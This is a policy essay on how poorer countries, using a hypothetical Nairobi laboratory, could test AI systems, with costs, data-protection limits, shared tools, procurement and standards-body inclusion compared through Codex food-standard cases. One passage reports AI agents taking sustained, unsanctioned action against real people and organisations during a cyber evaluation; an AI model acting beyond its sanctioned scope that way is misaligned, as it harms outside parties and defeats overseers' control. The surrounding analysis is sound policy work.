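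The runs were cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times, which would cost about $2,000 at the median price.

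The network took five months to build, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. If five specialists had worked on it full time for $10,000 a month each, their pay would have been $250,000, more than 100 times the cost of the 12 runs. A country that considered only the $168 would underestimate what such testing requires.

Despite the expertise behind the network, a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also quickly became less useful. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, but two have done so on every attempt, so the network can now show which of them is stronger only by their speed and cost. The Kiswahili prompts in the budget above would probably stay useful for longer, provided that developers did not train on them.

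Testing dangerous abilities can also cause harm. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since changed the security of its testing environment and says there is more to do. A new laboratory with two engineers would find it harder to notice such an incident, let alone contain it.

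### Kenya's data-protection difficulty

Suppose the Nairobi laboratory would rather use real patient messages, because invented ones might miss how people in Mombasa mix languages. The real messages contain names and illnesses, so data protection law applies.

Dias describes how AICE Africa, an AI research organisation based in Kenya, used federated learning and blockchain cryptography to assess AI safety while complying with Kenya's Data Protection Act and other countries' rules on keeping data within their borders. Federated learning trains a model on data where they are stored, so nobody has to collect them in one place. Both techniques are difficult and expensive. Dias argues that methods such as anonymisation could protect privacy equally well for a fraction of the cost, but that AICE Africa had no other legal option.

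Dias's claim about anonymisation seems too confident for patients' messages. Deleting a woman's name does little to hide her identity if the message mentions a rare disease and a small village. She also doesn't name the provisions that ruled out anonymised data, so the obstacle may have been the law itself or a cautious reading of it. Guidance on testing AI from Kenya's data protection authority could settle this at little cost.

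The five-language test avoids the difficulty because people write all its prompts specifically for the test. A laboratory could do most of its testing with prompts like these, then run a small final check on real messages inside the hospital, without copying them elsewhere.

Foreign law can block access to evidence too. Dias explains that the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act prohibits companies from giving foreign authorities personal communications, even anonymised, unless a legal assistance treaty or a special data-sharing agreement is in place. A Kenyan regulator investigating harmful conversations with an American chatbot might therefore be unable to get the records from the developer.

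### Sharing tools and staff

IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore compiled with Rwanda, lists funding, data and expertise among the main constraints that small states reported. Several projects aim to share these resources, but they are at very different stages.

| Project | What exists | What is only announced |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and Moonshot | Free testing software | |
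| Trusted AI Commons | A framework with 22 countries' endorsement | A shared collection of tools, with a secretariat in India |
| Global South AI Safety Research Network | Five founding partners and a wider group of members | Five projects |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | An agreement to create it | Shared work among its members |

Open tools are the most useful for now. The UK released Inspect in 2024 and later added dozens of ready-made tests. In 2026 it released parts of its other evaluation software and optstop, a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Singapore's Moonshot is also free. These tools could save the Nairobi laboratory months of programming, but it would still need an engineer to run them and people to write and translate tests and grade answers. Optstop would save the laboratory little if it reduced only model fees, but more if the laboratory used the same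 idea to decide how many answers people should grade.

The Trusted AI Commons came out of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. CPPR, an Indian think tank, describes a plan for an open collection of benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing tools and methods for reducing bias, which countries could choose from and adapt. UNICEF and 22 countries, including Brazil, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK, have endorsed it, but the United States has not. Participation is voluntary, and there seems to be no public sign yet that the collection has opened. Its value will depend on whether someone maintains it, since a test with outdated software or leaked questions could mislead a laboratory that has no staff to check it.

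Research organisations launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network at the same summit. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists Digital Futures Lab and a centre at IIT Madras, both in India, and ITS Rio in Brazil among the founders. The founders planned five projects for the following year: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance on procurement, better evaluation methods, and tests of health information systems. No results seem to be public yet.

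The network's strength is likely to be local knowledge. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. Some local languages describe this with a phrase that translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. A foreign engineer would probably not think to test for this.

Another speaker, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, noted that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate. His concern is reasonable because the same few specialists could be attending every network's meetings, which would leave them less time for testing.

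Southeast Asian governments agreed in 2025 to set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network, but it doesn't seem to have published any tests. It could build on existing work. Dias points to the region's guide on AI governance, which includes a template for assessing risks, and to SEA-HELM, a benchmark from AI Singapore that covers several Southeast Asian languages. A shared team could maintain such a benchmark for countries that can't each afford one. Shareef proposes similar pooling through the Caribbean Community, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Indian Ocean Commission.

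### Testing conditions in public contracts

A government with no AI law can still set conditions for what it buys. The United Nations Development Programme's study *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) draws on workshops and other work in eleven countries and territories. Its central finding is that many of the most important decisions about AI happen outside official policy, in procurement offices, supplier contracts and software updates.

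UNDP reports that people in Trinidad and Tobago, one of the eleven, identified procurement as a tool they can use before regulation is in place, and that officials are starting to ask suppliers harder questions before signing contracts. UNDP gives no example of a supplier that lost a contract over a failed test, so its account is better evidence that the approach is practical than that it makes products safer.

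Besides covering changes to the model, a contract for the hospital chatbot could require the supplier to give testers free access to the finished product. It could also let the hospital publish the results, and end the contract if a retest found too many dangerous answers. These terms would provide access and some authority, but the hospital would still have to find the graders.

Procurement does nothing about chatbots that citizens use on their own phones. Many governments also lack the staff to use it well, and UNDP's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States* (2026) describes purchasing rules in small island states as rigid and slow to keep up with technology. Small states also have little bargaining power. Shareef writes that a small state buying a digital identity system may find two credible suppliers, for whom the contract is "a rounding error". If the state demanded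 a test in its own language, they might both decline to bid. Suppliers would find it harder to ignore several Caribbean states that issued the same requirement together.

A country also needs someone responsible for acting on bad test results. UNDP reports in *Seeing Around the Bend* that its work in Rwanda revealed a need for clearer coordination over AI risks and over who should escalate them. Without that coordination, a hospital might stop using an unsafe chatbot while a clinic in the next district continued to use it.

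### What to test first

Dias advises countries with few resources to start with critical uses of AI, such as health care, education, energy, finance and national security. A country following this advice would prioritise checking a hospital chatbot over checking the frontier model it runs on. Dias also suggests checking how organisations manage AI, which is easier than testing the technology.

There is a serious argument for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities first. A model that can break into a well-defended network could be used against a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in London. Countries that leave these tests to others have to trust what the testers choose to publish, and may learn of a danger only after the model is released.

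A test result is more useful if the country can act on it. If Kenya found that an unreleased American model was dangerous, it would have no legal means of delaying the release. But if it found that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in Kiswahili, a public hospital could immediately refuse to buy it. Kenya can also use much of what the UK publishes about hacking. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's cyber agency advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That advice applies equally in Kenya, which can use it for free.

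Most poorer countries should begin by testing AI applications used in important public services. The UK is unlikely to test a Kenyan hospital's chatbot in Luo. It already has a simulated company network for testing AI, so building another in Nairobi would largely repeat British work.

Testing only finished applications would waste money if ten ministries bought products built on the same model and each paid to discover the same weakness in Kiswahili. A shared test of that model's safeguards in local languages would be a sensible second step. It would cost about as much as the five-language test and need no secret material, and regulators in any country could use the results.

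Larger countries have more choice. India could probably afford a small team for frontier testing even on a reduced budget, and its security agencies may not want to depend on foreign findings. Smaller countries could keep a few people in practice by testing open models and taking part in joint exercises, as Kenya did when it wrote fraud tasks for the Network. These people could not match the British institute's work, but they could read a British report and tell their health ministry which parts applied to the country's hospitals.

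## The case for including low- and middle-income countries

If most poorer countries should start by testing AI in their own hospitals and schools, they need a good reason to spend scarce staff on international committees as well. The main argument for including them has four premises:

1. People in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) use the models widely.
2. Tests designed elsewhere miss some of the failures these people meet.
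3. Local participants know things about those failures that outsiders don't.
4. A place in standard-setting is a good way to use that knowledge.

### Use, missed failures and local knowledge

The claim about use is clearly true of some large countries. Dias cites a marketing company's estimate that India accounts for 16% of ChatGPT's visitors and Brazil 5.8%, more than any other country except the United States. The claim is much less true of the poorest countries, where only 27% of people have internet access, according to Okolo and Raji. AI can still affect people who are offline if their government uses it to decide where to spend money.

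Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explain that existing algorithms for road maintenance did badly in Tanzania because their developers had trained them on smooth American and European roads. More than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt roads. The government and a group of researchers had to label a Tanzanian dataset by hand and train a new algorithm from scratch. The old algorithms would probably have scored well in a test on American roads.

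But tests can also miss failures in the testers' own country. Anthony and colleagues describe commercial algorithms in American healthcare whose racial bias cut the number of Black patients they identified for necessary care by more than half. The distance between the testers and the people affected seems to matter more than a country's income, which is only a rough guide to that distance. Some tests, such as those for hacking ability, need no local version.

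RAi UK's *Responsible AI to Enable Flourishing in and by Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025) draws on projects in India, Indonesia, Africa and South America. It concludes that the challenges of some communities "cannot be imagined from outside". This conclusion rests on the views of workshop participants rather than an experiment. A direct test would give local and foreign teams the same model and the same number of hours, then compare the failures each team found. Still, the American bias test had no questions about caste, which makes it hard to doubt that outsiders can miss local problems.

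It is less clear who counts as local. Indonesia has over 700 languages, so an official in Jakarta may know little more than a foreigner about how patients on a distant island describe their symptoms. RAi UK also warns that grassroots organisations have to work within old social hierarchies and may have no interest in challenging them. A group whose leaders all come from one caste might not think to test for caste bias.

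### Hiring local testers instead

Even if all this is true, developers could hire local testers without any change to standards committees, as OpenAI did in India for its IndQA benchmark. A developer can start this work next week and correct the model directly, while a committee may take three years to produce a standard that doesn't cover the fault. Most local knowledge would also have no obvious place in ISO/IEC 42119-8, the planned standard for testing chatbots. A list of Kenyan slurs, or the phrase "thrown away water" for the start of labour, belongs in a test set rather than a general standard.

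Hiring local testers has limits too, because the developer chooses which languages to test and which results to publish, and may decide that a language with few paying customers isn't worth the expense. A tester who finds that a judge model misgrades answers in Somali can help one developer correct it, whereas a member of the standard's working group could propose that every laboratory check its judge model against human graders in each language it reports on. Few local findings would lead to such a rule, but it would apply to every test claimed to follow the standard.

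Food standards provide an example of this kind of influence. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, founded in the early 1960s by two United Nations agencies, the FAO and WHO, sets international food standards. *Codex in Motion*, by Wieck and Grant, describes its work on cadmium, a toxic metal that cocoa trees can take up from the soil. In 2017 a working group led by Ecuador, Ghana and Brazil, all cocoa producers, sorted chocolate by its percentage of cocoa solids. The committee then based its proposed limits on those categories, an influence that a consultant to one chocolate company would probably not have had.

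The fourth premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Hiring local testers is the better way to find failures and write test questions, and a committee seat is useful when such a problem needs a rule that covers everyone. Liaison status can be enough, as it was for MLCommons.

### Legitimacy

The legitimacy argument is that people who must live under a rule should help to write it, even if they have no special knowledge and the rule turns out no better. Anthony and colleagues argue along these lines that decisions about AI's purpose and safeguards are concentrated in the Global North, while people everywhere feel the effects. RAi UK calls LMICs "regulation takers" because they adopt rules designed for the EU or the United States. Okolo and Raji complain that the EU's AI Act influences countries that had no part in drafting it.

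Technical standards are voluntary, but they can still constrain countries through trade law. Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, argues that the voluntary Codex food standards strip national regulators of their discretion because of a WTO agreement on food safety. Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*, add that many poorer countries copy Codex standards word for word into their laws. They also find that WTO rules have turned Codex standards from an intended minimum into an effective maximum, since a country with stricter rules risks a trade dispute. Trade law could have the same effect on standards for AI inside physical products.

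However, a government's vote may not represent the people affected. In *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) counted who attended the Codex committee on food labelling between 2016 and 2023. Health ministries supplied 13.5% of national delegates and civil society groups 0.9%. Other ministries, such as trade and agriculture, supplied 59.8%, and industry 16.1%. If AI delegations had a similar makeup, Kenya's government could vote on behalf of patients in Mombasa without sending anyone who had worked with them.

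### Trade

The trade argument is that exporters bear the cost of rules written elsewhere, so their countries should help write them. RAi UK warns that markets could fracture if countries diverge from American and European rules, even for sound local reasons. Wieck and Grant cite research finding that developing countries gain more than developed ones from common food safety standards.

Wieck and Grant's clearest case is Sri Lankan cinnamon. In 2004 the EU began turning away shipments that contained sulphur dioxide, for which there was no international limit. Codex set one in July 2006, the EU adopted it, and from 2007 Sri Lanka's cinnamon exports to the EU grew by more than 10% a year on average. Exports to the United States and Mexico also more than doubled over a similar period, so rising demand probably explains part of the growth. Wieck and Grant report that a separate statistical analysis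 supports their case studies.

Sri Lanka gained because a workable limit existed, but that doesn't show it had to help write the limit. The trade argument is therefore a better case for having international standards than for including LMICs in writing them. It supports including them mainly where the details favour some exporters over others, as when a testing standard requires equipment that a small Kenyan supplier can't afford. It is also stronger for India, which sells software abroad, than for the many LMICs that buy nearly all their AI. Dias notes that most of these countries have few local developers.

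### Shared risk

A dangerous product in one country can harm people in others. Wieck and Grant recount that in 2008, Chinese milk products contaminated with the chemical melamine reached 47 countries. AI incidents often cross borders too, as Virkkunen noted after the hacking of Hugging Face. A safeguard that fails only in Khmer can endanger people well beyond Cambodia.

This argument gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay for testing in poorer ones, but it is a weaker case for giving those countries seats on committees. Someone added the melamine to the milk deliberately, and the limit Codex later set covers only accidental and unavoidable traces. It would have taken inspectors and laboratories in China, rather than a better-written limit, to stop the milk. Similarly, a Cambodian laboratory that tests models in Khmer and warns other countries would reduce the shared risk whether or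 not Cambodia voted in SC 42.

### Slower work and weaker requirements

Each new member brings another position to reconcile, and AI developers won't wait for members to agree. Codex has 188 member countries plus the EU and takes 4.2 years on average to develop a standard. It abandoned a standard for processed cheese after more than ten years of discussion. The ten-member Network finished its first guide within months.

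Yet Codex has also worked fast with the same large membership. It agreed limits for melamine in July 2010, less than two years after experts first met on the subject. It took about as long to agree guidance on melons, after American investigators traced a salmonella outbreak to a Honduran firm. In such cases Codex can skip two of its eight steps. Disagreement among members seems to affect its speed more than the size of the membership does. ConfectioneryNews' *Members show support for Codex* (2003) reports that independent evaluators asked for both faster work and greater inclusion of developing countries, so they evidently thought the two were compatible. Two years is still far too long to wait for advice on a newly discovered jailbreak, so a small group of institutes should issue urgent advice first.

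A related objection is that a standard needing broad agreement will contain only what nobody strongly opposes, and that if trade law then turns it into a ceiling, a weak standard is worse than none. The cadmium dispute seems at first to be an example. The Codex committee proposed a limit of 0.3 milligrams per kilogram for chocolate with less than 30% cocoa solids, while the EU and Norway wanted 0.1 to protect children.

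But when the proposal reached the full Commission in 2019, some African countries objected that 0.3 was too lax. Their exporters already met the EU's stricter limit, and the countries feared that a looser one would hurt those exports. Poorer members, then, don't always favor weaker rules. AI testing standards are also somewhat protected from being weakened, since they mostly let each country set its own pass marks and don't need unanimous approval. Members could still weaken a test method by changing "shall" to "should", but rich members can do that as well as poorer ones.

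### No single interest

The same dispute shows why it is a mistake to treat "the Global South" as a bloc. The limit that some African countries found too lax threatened to increase rejections of exports from some Latin American and Caribbean countries. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy website, objects that the term groups diverse countries into one category. If a committee gave one country a seat to represent the South, that country could present its own interests as those of the whole group.

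The differences among LMICs are a sound objection to bloc seats, but not to including countries that speak for themselves. If anything, these differences are a reason to hear from more LMICs. The United States and the EU also have disputes, and nobody concludes that one of them should leave the committee.

### Leaks

If each member has a 1% chance of leaking dangerous material in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten members (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 40% with 50. A leaked method for getting past a model's safeguards would help attackers everywhere, and nobody could take it back.

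The calculation is a good reason to limit who holds sensitive findings, but most standards work doesn't require them. A committee can write rules for sampling, scoring and record-keeping without seeing a working attack. Giving more countries a vote doesn't raise the risk of a leak unless more people also receive the findings. A group that does need sensitive findings should choose members by how well they can protect that material rather than by national income, since careless staff in a rich country can leak it too.

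### Scarce experts

A country with two AI specialists might have no one to test chatbots while its only tester attends meetings in Geneva, or after a foreign company recruits the tester there. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. Dias observes that the poorest countries naturally put hunger and ethnic violence ahead of AI assurance.

Specialists' work on standards committees can overlap with their work for their own country. For example, a specialist has to test some chatbots to comment usefully on a standard for testing them, and the health ministry can use the results. Online meetings also save travel. When the Codex labelling committee met online in 2021, participation rose by about half for most groups, though not for civil society. But a government may reasonably decide that its specialists have more urgent work. It should be free to skip most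 meetings and return when a draft affects it.

### What the Codex fund achieved

Critics of inclusion can also say that membership is symbolic for countries that can't afford to attend meetings. Codex is a good test because it has spent two decades working on this problem. UN News' *$40 million UN trust fund to help poor countries food safety forum* reported the launch of a fund for countries that could not participate fully because of the cost of meetings. Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund* reports that the fund helped 2,359 participants attend meetings and more than 1,100 attend training from 2004 to 2015.

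*Public health round-up* (2015), a news column in the WHO's *Bulletin*, reported that the final evaluation found the fund had substantially increased participation. Attendance is a weak measure of influence, though, and FAO records that several delegations had asked for an analysis of the fund's impact as well as statistics. Participation was still unequal in the years after the fund closed. Low-income countries made up only 4.9% of delegations at the labelling committee, though they were about 14% of the world's countries in 2016, while high-income countries made up 47.9% of delegations. Without figures from before 2004, these shares can't show how much the fund changed participation.

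Catherine Mulholland, who managed the fund at the WHO, blamed domestic barriers such as weak national committees, little political support and poor understanding of how Codex works. A second fund, which began in 2016, therefore paid for national projects lasting up to three years. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* reports that 43 projects in 62 countries led to more proposals, national positions and data from poorer members. These outcomes are much closer to influence than attendance is, but the programme reported them itself.

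A separate evaluation gives some support for funding capacity in developing countries. Food Safety News' *STDF review is mainly positive about the program’s impact* (2024) describes a facility that helps these countries with food safety and with plant and animal health. The evaluators relied on more than 130 interviews, including with donors and partners, and 81 survey responses. They concluded that the facility had increased the countries' capacity. This capacity is the ability to run safety systems at home, and better systems don't automatically change international standards.

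The second Codex fund was supposed to run until 2027 on $3.3 million a year, all from donors. According to Codex Alimentarius' *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*, it was closing by late 2025 because of financial difficulties. The Executive Committee was asking members how else to support the countries that had relied on it. An AI programme that depended on yearly donations could also close before a standard was finished.

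Companies may also fill a country's seat when its government can't afford to send its own delegates. Boatwright and colleagues found that, on average, six countries chose industry representatives for at least half of their delegation to the labelling committee. Costa Rica, Mozambique and Malaysia sent only industry representatives. A ministry with no travel budget might likewise let a developer's local employee speak for it on AI testing. The objection is therefore correct about unfunded seats, and the best reply is to fund them.

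### Forms of inclusion compared

A committee can include LMICs in several ways. Under full membership, every country has a vote and may send experts. Tiered membership gives countries or organisations different rights, for example to vote, to speak or to see sensitive material. Under regional representation, neighbouring countries share a delegate or agree on a common text. Paid technical roles go to individual experts from LMICs, who draft or try out a standard but don't vote. The table gives a judgement of how far each form meets the objections.

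| Objection | Full membership | Tiered membership | Regional representation | Paid technical roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It slows urgent work | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| It weakens requirements | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sensitive findings may leak | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| It draws experts from home | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| A seat without resources is symbolic | No | No | Partly | Yes |
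| Poorer countries have no single interest | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Full membership does badly here, but it best satisfies the legitimacy argument because a country with a vote can oppose a text that its own regulators may later have to use, even if it took no part in the drafting.

Codex Alimentarius already has tiers of participation. In June 2026, it listed 189 members, which vote, and 246 observer organisations, which can speak and circulate papers but not vote. For AI, tiers make most sense as a way to restrict access to dangerous material. Using them to restrict votes would leave poorer countries with even less influence than they have now.

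Regional work can also be a first step towards a global standard. Codex has an Asian standard for laver, an edible seaweed, and COLEAD's *Looking back at the 48th Codex Alimentarius Commission* reports that members approved work to turn it into an international one, as well as work on an African standard for dried fish. East African countries could similarly agree on how to score messages that mix Kiswahili and English, test the method, and then offer it to SC 42. But a shared delegate may have to choose between neighbours who disagree.

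Paid technical roles answer more of the objections than any other form of inclusion because they add working time without adding votes. They don't satisfy the legitimacy argument, since the experts don't represent anyone, and they could worsen the shortage of experts in their home countries unless the work is part-time. *Embed Multisectoral Governance Mechanisms in the Pandemic Instrument for One Health Action* suggests a stronger version for standard-setting bodies, in which under-represented countries co-chair committees and receive training and financial support.

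The best arrangement would probably combine votes open to every country, paid part-time experts in the working groups, regional bodies to share those experts, and restricted access to dangerous findings. The paid roles would be fairly cheap. On the earlier estimate of 150 days' work and $24,000 in travel over three years, one expert paid $25 an hour would cost $54,000. Five experts would cost $270,000, or $90,000 a year, compared with the $3.3 million a year planned for the second Codex fund. To avoid a shortfall like that fund's, sponsors should commit the whole amount before drafting begins.
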